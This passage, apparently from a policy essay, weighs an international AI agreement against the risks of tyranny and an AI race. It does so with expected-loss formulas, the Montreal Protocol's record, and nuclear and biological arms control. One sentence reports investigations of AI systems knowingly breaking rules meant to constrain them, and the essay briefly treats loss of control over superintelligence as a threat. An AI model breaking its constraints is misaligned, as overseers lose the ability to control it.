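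One commenter on Barnett's essay argues that people and states would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting totalitarianism, so a pause barely raises the risk of tyranny. If so, the main danger of an unenforceable pause is that it collapses and the race resumes. A reply points out that about 26% of humanity already lives in closed autocracies. This shows that tyranny is common within countries, but not that free countries would accept it from an international body. Another commenter suggests that a moratorium could exempt specific kinds of AI once experts judged them safe, which would make a permanent ban less likely. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* acknowledges that totalitarian actors could capture a monitoring regime, but does not consider this particularly likely.

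Barnett does not find a truly permanent ban particularly plausible, and he agrees that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. In 2023, he saw too little evidence that such a catastrophe was imminent, partly because the AI model GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality and act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites later investigations of AI systems that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. These incidents weaken the case for trusting AI based on GPT-4's behavior, though they do not show that extinction is imminent.

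### Tyranny as the prize for winning

A race could also end in tyranny. Rendall and colleagues discuss the argument that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world and end the system of independent states. For anyone who fears world government, this is the same danger that Caplan described, but it could arrive sooner.

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a technological breakthrough could let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications would prevent a country from monopolizing a breakthrough for long enough to do this. Some analysts still believe that espionage would make any lead short-lived. But a lead of several months matters more if AI advances as fast as in Gan's scenario, where the whole takeoff lasts 18 months.

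People can use superintelligence to rule the world only if they can control it. Someone who thinks a race has a 90% chance of ending in loss of control can therefore assign at most a 10% chance to this kind of tyranny. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10% has much more reason to worry about who wins the race. The danger of concentrated power could thus persuade people who are not very worried about misaligned AI to support an agreement.

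### How much tyranny risk an agreement can add

Since either path could lead to tyranny, only the difference between them counts. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of extinction without and with the agreement, and t₀ and t₁ the corresponding probabilities of lasting tyranny. Let b be the badness of tyranny relative to extinction. A permanent loss of control over AI counts here as equivalent to extinction. The expected loss is p₀ + b × t₀ without the agreement and p₁ + b × t₁ with it, so the agreement is better if

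p₀ − p₁ > b × (t₁ − t₀)

Leaving aside the costs of delay and enforcement, an agreement does more good than harm if the fall in extinction risk exceeds b times the rise in tyranny risk. This is the ledger's inequality without those costs, with b equal to G/V and t₁ − t₀ equal to q. The table shows how far an agreement that cuts extinction risk by five percentage points could raise the risk of tyranny before it did more harm than good. The last column includes the ledger's three units for delay and enforcement.

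| Badness of tyranny relative to extinction (b) | Largest acceptable rise in tyranny risk | Same, after other costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 5 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

The value of b depends on whether people can recover their freedom and on what life is like until they do. Suppose that a free future is worth 1 and extinction 0. If r is the chance that the tyranny never ends and v is the value of a future spent under it, then

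b = r × (1 − v)

This assumes that if the tyranny ends, the future is long enough for the lost years to matter little. A b of 0.3 could describe a permanent regime under which life is 70% as good as in a free world, or a regime under which life is worth nothing but there is a 70% chance of recovery. A b of 1 could describe a permanent tyranny under which life is worth no more than extinction.

b exceeds 1 only if life under the tyranny is worse than not existing. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, though he also notes that 75% of Cambodians were still alive after three years of Khmer Rouge rule. At b = 2, a permanent tyranny contains as much suffering as a free future would contain good. If the same tyranny had an 85% chance of ending, its b would be only 0.3.

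Recovery matters less to people alive now, because a tyranny that outlasts them is permanent for them. On the impersonal view, a 1,000-year tyranny followed by full recovery would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future, so b would be close to zero.

A permanent ban on superintelligence can also have a high b, even if it oppresses no one. With the life expectancies in Bostrom's simplest timing model, the ban would be 97% as bad as extinction for people alive now, or 33% as bad if superintelligence would add only 20 years of life.

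Caplan's estimates provide a severe test. Suppose that an agreement permanently merged all countries into one and thereby raised the risk of lasting tyranny from 0.1% to 25%. To pass, it would have to cut extinction risk by more than about 7.5 points at b = 0.3, 25 points at b = 1 and 50 points at b = 2. If the baseline extinction risk were 10%, the agreement could pass only at b = 0.3. Kokotajlo's estimates for Plan A imply a cut of more than 35 points, which would be enough at b = 0.3 and b = 1. But Plan A has no global regulator, so this test is much too harsh for it.

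The next table includes tyranny on both paths. It assumes that enforcing the agreement adds a 2% chance of tyranny and that humanity eventually builds superintelligence anyway. If people keep control of it, the chance that a small group uses it to seize lasting power is 10% in a race. Under the agreement, that chance either stays at 10% or falls to 5% because governments have used the time to build better institutions. All these inputs are illustrative.

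| Extinction risk without and with the agreement | Chance of a power grab under the agreement | Tyranny risk without and with the agreement | Agreement is better if b is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 10% | 5% and 9.8% | below 6.3 |
| 50% and 20% | 5% | 5% and 5.9% | below 33 |
| 10% and 5% | 10% | 9% and 11.3% | below 2.2 |
| 10% and 5% | 5% | 9% and 6.7% | any value |

If institutions do not improve, the agreement raises the risk of tyranny by more than the two points that enforcement adds, because preventing extinction also makes it more likely that people will control a superintelligence that someone can misuse. In the last row, better institutions more than offset this increase, and the agreement reduces the risk of both tyranny and extinction. Scher and colleagues' claim that their treaty carries less authoritarian risk than a race therefore depends largely on what governments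 do with the time it gives them. If the treaty ended with one global AI project under weak oversight, a small group might still gain the power that the halt was meant to deny it.

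## What the Montreal Protocol cost and saved

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Economists can compare the treaty's record with the forecasts, which they cannot do for any AI treaty. The most important of the chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, solvents and foam. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and later amendments turned that cut into a phase-out.

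### What the US government expected

Four months before the signing, the president's Council of Economic Advisers sent the White House a memo, Moore's *Ozone Background Paper* (1987). Drawing on a risk assessment by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the memo reported that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700, so the freeze and first cut would prevent 93% of the deaths that all the measures together would prevent. Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous".

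EPA published the final version of its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* in August 1988, after the Senate had approved the treaty, though a draft had come out earlier. Cass Sunstein reports the agency's estimates for the United States in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
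| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| All countries join the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

EPA projected that skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 if the world halved its CFC use. That reduction is about five times the one in the May 1987 memo, but even a fifth of EPA's benefit would be 34 times the cost. The total benefit also depends on the low discount rate the government chose. A benefit 100 years away keeps 14% of its value at a discount rate of 2% a year, but only 0.1% at 7%.

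The United States would have gained from acting alone because it used a large share of the world's CFCs and could replace them cheaply. But by 2100, emissions from other countries would have cancelled almost all the effect on the ozone layer. The treaty added $2.2 trillion to the benefit of acting alone, at no extra cost to Americans. If the United States would have acted anyway, only that $2.2 trillion of its full $3.6 trillion benefit came from the treaty.

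Sunstein contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Prominent analyses found that the United States would spend a great deal and gain little if it complied alone, and would probably lose more than it gained even if every party complied. He argues that these perceived costs and benefits explain why the United States took the lead on the Montreal Protocol but rejected Kyoto. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objects that the two problems differ more than Sunstein allows and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

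Historians of the decision also disagree about how much economic analysis mattered. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio 2003) finds that economic arguments played a significant role. Reiner Grundmann, writing on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012), instead credits a coalition of scientists and officials who prevailed despite White House resistance. The two accounts are compatible if the coalition used the economic analysis to win over sceptics.

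### The global account

For the Montreal Protocol's tenth anniversary, Environment Canada commissioned an estimate of the treaty's worldwide costs and benefits. Smith, Vodden and colleagues (1997), in *Avantages et coûts mondiaux du Protocole de Montréal*, compared the amended treaty with a world without limits from 1987 to 2060. At a discount rate of 5%, they put the cost of compliance at $235 billion in 1997 dollars. They estimated that less ultraviolet damage would save $459 billion, made up of $238 billion in fisheries, $191 billion in farming and $30 billion in materials such as plastics.

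The money total excludes health effects because the researchers found no way to price them for the whole world. They estimated that the treaty would prevent 333,500 deaths from skin cancer, 129 million cataracts and 20.6 million cases of skin cancer. Their text gives 3.4 million skin cancer cases instead, but this must be a mistake, because they also estimate that a 20-year delay in introducing the treaty would have caused almost 8 million extra cases.

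The dollar figures are less reliable than they look. Smith and colleagues scaled up American estimates according to each industry's share of world output, and their range runs from half to double the central figure. They also warn that the fisheries estimate is an upper limit, because newer research found smaller effects on plankton. The other benefits total $221 billion, which is less than the cost.

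The next table, in billions of dollars, reveals another problem.

| Discount rate | Benefits, excluding health | Costs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 570 | 394 | 176 |
| 5% | 459 | 235 | 224 |
| 7% | 406 | 126 | 280 |

Smith and colleagues' results show net benefits shrinking as the discount rate falls, although their text says they grow. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% reduces the benefits as much as if they arrived after about nine years on average, and the costs as much as if they arrived after about 30. This timing is implausible because the treaty's spending on new equipment came early, while the damage it prevented would have grown until 2060.

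The case for the treaty therefore depends mainly on health. Sunstein reports a version of the account that adds $333 billion for avoided deaths and $339 billion for other cancers and cataracts, raising the net benefit to about $900 billion. The sum for deaths works out to $1 million each, apparently without discounting. Valuing each death at $10 million and discounting it at 5% for 50 years would give a similar total, about $290 billion.

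### Forecast costs and actual costs

Smith and colleagues conclude that replacing the chemicals cost much less than forecasters first expected. In industrial countries, makers of spray cans saved $0.88 per kilogram of CFCs they replaced, because other propellants were cheaper. Electronics companies first bought expensive equipment to recycle their solvents, then found cheaper processes that needed much less solvent. Refrigeration and air conditioning remained expensive, accounting for $95 billion of the $235 billion.

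The treaty helped keep costs down by limiting the total quantity of chemicals and letting each country decide how to meet the limit, so industries with cheap alternatives could switch first. The 1997 total is still largely a projection because it runs to 2060. It also covers more chemicals and deeper cuts than EPA's $21 billion, so comparing the two totals does not show how far off the original forecast was. The prices of individual substitutes are better evidence of that error.

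Ben Lieberman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, argued during the phase-out that official studies understated its cost and overstated its benefits. In *The High Cost of Cool*, he put the cost at $445 to $994 per American household. For the roughly 100 million households at the time, that totals $45–100 billion, at least twice EPA's figure for the milder 1987 cut. That cost would still be small compared with benefits of even a few hundred billion dollars.

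### What countries would have done anyway

The Canadian baseline leaves out measures that countries might have taken without a treaty. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch (1994) found that national income and two measures of public preferences explained most of the variation in these early cuts, and concluded that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) again found the cuts consistent with each country pursuing its own interest.

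Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, points out that many of Murdoch and Sandler's emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the data, and that the figures overstate cuts relative to what countries reported to the UN. In their 2009 reply, Murdoch and Sandler defend the figures as the information governments had when they decided.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion to Murdoch and Sandler, finding a larger role for the treaty. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied decisions to ratify and rejected the hypothesis that countries were free riding, or leaving the cuts to others. Their result is consistent with either view, because countries have no reason to free ride if cutting emissions is already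 in their interest.

Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right, their finding covers only the first few years, and Sunstein adds that countries may have cut early because they expected the treaty. EPA projected that American cuts alone would leave almost the whole problem in place by 2100, so the long-term benefit required participation by countries where CFC use was still growing. Cuts that would have happened anyway count toward neither the treaty's costs nor its benefits, so they make the treaty less important but not a worse bargain.

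The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* why the other countries joined. No world government exists to force countries to keep a treaty, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving. This is hard when cuts are expensive, because a country that leaves still benefits from everyone else's cuts. The Montreal Protocol changed the incentives by restricting trade in the chemicals with non-members and paying poorer countries to comply.

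Suppose joining costs a country 10 units more than it gains from better ozone protection, and staying out costs it 0.2 units of trade for every member. It will join once the treaty has more than 50 members. If richer countries pay half the net cost, the threshold falls to 25. Each new member makes staying out more expensive, so membership can grow quickly once it passes the threshold.

Developing countries received payments from a fund that started with $400 million, according to Sunstein. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person also got ten extra years to comply. These terms mattered most to governments that saw little benefit in cutting their use. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, for example, so the health argument was weaker in much of the world.

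### Simulating a world without the treaty

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which production of these chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The model behind the Canadian study stopped at a 50% loss, so it may have understated the damage in later decades. But Newman's scenario is an upper limit on what the treaty prevented, because governments would probably have reacted long before two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone.

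CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, but neither the EPA nor the Canadian totals include a monetary value for the warming that the treaty prevented. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) quotes the UN-backed ozone assessment of 2022, which estimates that the treaty will avoid 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century, again compared with an extreme scenario of uncontrolled growth. A 2021 study by Paul Young and colleagues estimated the avoided warming at about 2.5°C by 2100, partly because intense ultraviolet radiation would have stunted plants that absorb carbon dioxide.

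Estimates based on measured emissions are more cautious. McLaughlin (2017) reports a study that found the American phase-out reduced emissions by the equivalent of 170 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from 2008 to 2014, about half as much as the country's reduction in other greenhouse gases. Governments signed the treaty to protect the ozone layer, so this climate benefit was largely luck, and an analyst could not assume that an AI treaty would bring a similar one.

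### How scientists caught a secret producer

By 2010, the treaty had banned almost all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, probably because someone was making the gas again, and that the source was in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11.

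In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

Scientists took more than five years to expose the CFC-11 violation. The delay did limited harm because the ozone layer responds slowly to a few years of extra emissions, but in Gan's main example of an AI pause, a breakout could succeed within a year. Scientists could also detect CFC-11 without entering a factory because the gas drifted across borders to foreign instruments. An illegal AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, though a large one needs chips and electricity that inspectors could look for.

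### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Complying with an AI agreement could cost far more per person than complying with the Montreal Protocol. EPA's $21 billion is about $60 billion at 2023 prices, or less than $200 per American. By Jones's formulas, delaying a safe AI by one year could cost $37,000 per person even if AI brought only economic growth. Manufacturers found other chemicals, so people could keep their refrigerators, but no existing product offers the benefits of superintelligence without the danger.

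Substitutes also changed the politics. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, dismissed the ozone theory as speculative in the 1970s. It supported an international freeze in 1986, after American producers had made progress on alternatives that they could sell worldwide. An AI company that accepts a cap has no replacement to sell, unless the agreement favours safer systems that the company already makes.

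Acting alone is also riskier with AI than it was with CFCs. American CFC cuts helped Americans whatever other countries did. In Gan's two-country model, limits on the leading country's labs can increase the global risk if the rival keeps racing. Kokotajlo nevertheless hopes that American limits would make China more willing to sign a treaty. But in 1987, the head of the EPA warned that if America imposed limits on its own, some countries might see no need to join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

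Some parts of the treaty would be easier to copy. A comment by the Federal Trade Commission describes how the EPA controlled the companies that made CFCs instead of the many businesses that used them. Proposals to monitor AI chips in large data centers similarly rely on there being relatively few sites to monitor. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from places without certified oversight. This would give outsiders a reason to join, as the CFC trade restrictions did. Such pressure works best on countries that depend on trade with members, so it would be least effective against the United States or China if either refused to sign.

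The ozone treaty is also evidence against Caplan's scenario in which a broad environmental agreement grows into a world government. Nearly every country joined, and the treaty had trade penalties, a common fund and rules that became stricter over time, yet its members remained independent. But it regulated a small group of chemicals, and an AI agreement might affect much of the economy.

Governments could start with imperfect ozone limits and correct them later. They tightened the limits in 1990, 1992 and 1995 as the science became clearer and substitutes improved, and they could measure whether the ozone layer was responding. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe in this way, even after a treaty takes effect. In Gan's takeoff scenario, most of the danger comes in the last few months, so a correction at a meeting two years later would be too late.

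## What nuclear and biological arms control achieved

Scientists could check the ozone treaty by measuring the ozone layer. Arms control treaties are harder to judge because their main purpose is to prevent wars, and nobody can count wars that did not happen. Researchers measure what they can, such as how many countries sought nuclear weapons or how much governments spent on missiles, and infer the rest.

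In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if war comes, and to lower the cost of preparing for it. The yearly net benefit of a treaty is then

(p₀ × L₀ − p₁ × L₁) + (M₀ − M₁) − C

where p is the annual chance of war, L the loss if war happens and M military spending. As in the example ledger, C is the cost of verification, and 0 and 1 mark the world without and with the treaty.

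The aims of making war less likely and less destructive can conflict. Suppose a treaty shrinks two arsenals enough that a war would do 30% less damage, but also gives a surprise attack a better chance of disarming the other side. If the annual chance of war rises from 1% to 1.5% as a result, the expected annual loss goes up by 5%, because 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05.

Governments also sign treaties to gain military advantage, which is not on this list. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) names it as a third purpose alongside disarmament and stability, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Military advantage adds nothing to the total benefit for the world, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

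### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop countries from seeking the bomb?

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), five countries kept their nuclear weapons and all other members promised not to acquire any. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to its inspections.

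But Kennedy's warning does not show what would have happened without the treaty. Many countries may never have wanted the bomb, and others had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Comparing members with non-members does not show it either, because states that are unlikely to build weapons are more likely to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* contrasts a country that gives up nothing by joining with one that wants the bomb but joins under pressure from its allies. The treaty restrains only the second, and researchers cannot easily tell the two apart because a government with nuclear ambitions has good reason to hide them.

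In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that had similar estimates and were alike in other measurable ways. According to CSIS, they found that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it, or 83% lower.

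That figure is too high if the matching missed hidden motives. If the treaty had no effect and hidden motives explained the whole gap, countries pursuing the bomb would need to have had about six times the odds of staying outside the treaty that similar-looking countries had. A difference that large seems unlikely after matching, and CSIS notes that in Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests only a large bias would reverse their finding. A smaller bias could still exaggerate the treaty's effect.

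The data are also limited. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and those that did kept the start and end dates of their programmes secret, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's conclusion. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study the most credible so far, but suspects that statistics may never settle the question, because nobody can randomly assign countries to join the treaty.

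Even a perfect comparison of members and non-members would miss some of the treaty's effect. *Signing Away the Bomb* presents evidence that members are more likely to comply when few others have cheated. If a member's restraint also reassures neighbours outside the treaty, those neighbours become less likely to seek the bomb too, which narrows the measured gap between members and non-members.

Fuhrmann and Lupu also don't measure the chance of war. Fewer nuclear states presumably means fewer ways for a nuclear war to start, but the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make rivals more cautious. Anyone who converts the 83% into a lower chance of war has to take a side in that dispute.

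### What limits on missiles and warheads saved

The third of Schelling and Halperin's aims is the easiest to measure in dollars. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) estimates how much the Defense Department would spend beyond existing plans, in 2020 dollars, if the treaty lapsed and the United States returned to the limits of earlier treaties.

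| Warheads after expansion | Mostly adding warheads to each missile | Mostly buying more missiles, submarines and bombers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700–2,200 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3,000–3,500 | $0.1 billion once | $114–172 billion once, then $3–8 billion a year |
| 6,000 | $88–149 billion once, then $4–10 billion a year | $410–439 billion once, then $24–28 billion a year |

The most expensive expansion would nearly triple planned production costs. The cheapest response is to change nothing. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate how likely each response was, so the table gives the costs of possible arms build-ups, and only the costs that New START prevented count as a benefit.

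The true cost of a large build-up could be higher, because the estimates leave out the cost of making new warheads and building new bases. Nuclear projects also tend to run over budget. America's new land-based missile, Sentinel, had exceeded its budget by at least 81% by 2024, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*. On the other hand, most of the money would be spent decades later. If the United States spent the $439 billion 20 years from now, the present value would be $243 billion at a discount rate of 3% and $113 billion at 7%.

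Arms limits left most nuclear spending in place. The Congressional Budget Office's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* estimated that the forces planned in 2017, when New START was in force, would cost $1.2 trillion over 30 years, or $40 billion a year.

### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, but much of it had stopped working earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect its limits. In 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not commit. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes him calling New START a "bad deal". His under secretary of state for arms control,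 Thomas DiNanno, objected that it left out Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal.

Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not talking (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (Associated Press, *Trump,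 Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

None of this yet shows what New START was worth. In March the Trump administration announced a nuclear review that is considering a larger arsenal, Adevărul reports, but extra missiles and submarines would probably not be ready before the late 2030s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's latest count, from the month before the treaty expired in February 2026, puts Russia's deployed warheads at 1,796, up from 1,588 in 2022, and America's at about 1,770, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. Russia's deployed force was therefore growing while the treaty was in force, so further growth would not by itself show that the expiry had an effect. The totals do not prove that either side broke the treaty's limit, because New START counted each bomber as a single warhead.

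### The chance of nuclear war

A small calculation shows how little the price of inspections matters compared with the chance of war. Suppose verification costs the United States $100 million a year, and a nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans. At $10 million per life, the war would be a loss of $1,000 trillion. Leaving aside savings on weapons, verification pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of war by

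$100 million / $1,000 trillion = 1 in 10 million

The middle row of the table corresponds to the figure Shulman and Thornley use, a 5% risk of nuclear catastrophe over a century. The other inputs are invented.

| Annual chance of war without the treaty | Yearly benefit if the treaty cuts it by a thousandth | Yearly benefit if the treaty cuts it by a tenth | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 0.001% |
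| 0.05% | $500 million | $50 billion | 0.02% |
| 0.001% | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |

The benefit varies by a factor of 100,000, and the historical record is too limited to narrow the range much. If the annual chance of nuclear war had been 1% since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would have been 45%. If arms control had lowered the annual chance to 0.9%, the chance of avoiding one would have been 49%. Eighty years without a nuclear war is therefore almost no evidence for one rate over the other, although the difference is worth $1 trillion a year if a war costs $1,000 trillion.

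Opponents of arms control can use the same arithmetic. A 6,000-warhead arsenal that cost an extra $28 billion a year would pay for itself if deterrence lowered the annual chance of war by one in 36,000. If a treaty made war more likely by one in ten million, for instance because one side relaxed while the other cheated, the expected harm would equal the whole verification budget. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a treaty raises or lowers the risk of war.

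Savings on weapons are a firmer basis for a treaty because they do not depend on the chance of war. The $100 million would be worth spending if it gave a one-in-30 chance of avoiding the smaller expansion, which would cost $3 billion a year at the low end.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best-known case in which one side relaxed and the other cheated. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By most accounts, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

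In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American agencies suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the site, and Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

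Sceptics think arms control usually goes this way. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States avoids confronting cheats to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The same danger exists in Gan's pause game, where a country that waits while its rival advances does worse than it would in an open race.

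It is less certain whether the convention left its compliant members worse off than they would have been without it. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty did not cause that restraint, though it made the decision harder to reverse. The United States could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The most likely harm was complacency, because countries that trusted the ban had less reason to invest in vaccines and detection. The Soviet Union also gained a lead in a kind of weapon that others had stopped studying.

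The lack of inspections hurt trust on both sides. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief.

*Our WMD treaties are working* includes the convention among agreements that have helped curb the spread and use of weapons of mass destruction, but acknowledges that some have had more impact than others. The Soviet record is compatible with this assessment, because a ban can discourage many small states and still fail to stop a large one. Such a failure would be more serious for an AI agreement if a single violator could cause the catastrophe.

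### When inspections help an attacker

It may seem odd that governments did not insist on inspectors for the biological ban, since inspectors could have made cheating harder. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the broader puzzle of why rivals seldom negotiate arms control at all. Arms races waste resources, and rivals could in principle agree to the same balance of power without paying for the weapons.

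Their explanation is that a country has to reveal enough to prove its compliance without revealing so much that it becomes vulnerable. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* notes that monitoring can also reveal other capabilities or targets. For example, a state that hides 20 mobile missiles cannot convince its rival of the number unless inspectors can visit every hiding place, but a rival that knows every hiding place can destroy all 20 in one attack. If convincing the rival takes more openness than the state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both would prefer one.

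An inspection that endangers a weak state may be harmless to a stronger one. New START allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but these did not make either side easy to disarm, because each had missile submarines that inspectors could not track at sea. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, one of the cases Coe and Vaynman study, was far weaker, and Saddam Hussein feared that full openness about his weapons would show Iran how little he had left.

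Plan A would deliberately leave each country's data centers exposed to attack by the other. If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments would probably resist this. Inspections that count chips without revealing what the chips compute would only partly ease the problem, because they would still show where the data centers are.

New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes Vaynman's newer argument that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make rivals more willing to limit their weapons. If she is right, the chance to sign an AI treaty may depend on events that have little to do with AI.

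In Coe and Vaynman's theory, governments sign arms control treaties when they can find a tolerable level of inspection, or when they care too little about the weapon to demand inspection. The average success of past treaties may therefore overstate what a treaty could achieve where inspection is dangerous and the stakes are high.

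## Splitting a treaty's benefit into adoption, compliance and effectiveness

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union because the Soviet government signed it and then cheated. An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Governments might also never adopt it, or might keep to limits that turn out to be too weak. An analyst can estimate these possibilities separately and combine them:

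expected risk reduction = a × (k × r − (1 − k) × h) × p₀

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| a | probability that governments adopt the treaty | 10% |
| k | probability that they keep to it, once they have adopted it | 60% |
| r | share by which the treaty cuts the risk if they keep to it | 50% |
| h | share by which the treaty raises the risk if someone breaks it | 10% |
| p₀ | probability of catastrophe without the treaty | 25% |

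The inputs are round numbers for illustration and do not come from a published estimate for an AI treaty. They give

0.10 × (0.60 × 0.50 − 0.40 × 0.10) × 25% = 0.65%

The prospect of a treaty therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.65 percentage points, from 25% to 24.35%. Once governments have adopted the treaty, a is 100% and the expected benefit is 6.5 points. This second figure should be compared with the example ledger's break-even value of four points, because the world bears the costs of delay and inspections only if governments adopt the treaty.

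### What each factor assumes

The adoption probability has to refer to particular terms and a deadline. Some kind of AI treaty this century is much more likely than a verified pause by 2030.

Compliance then means keeping those terms for the treaty's full duration. If the chance of a breakdown is 5% a year, the treaty has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty.

Here, r is the cut in risk if everyone complies. Kokotajlo's 15% risk under Plan A already includes the chance that the deal collapses, so using it to calculate r and then multiplying by k would count that chance twice.

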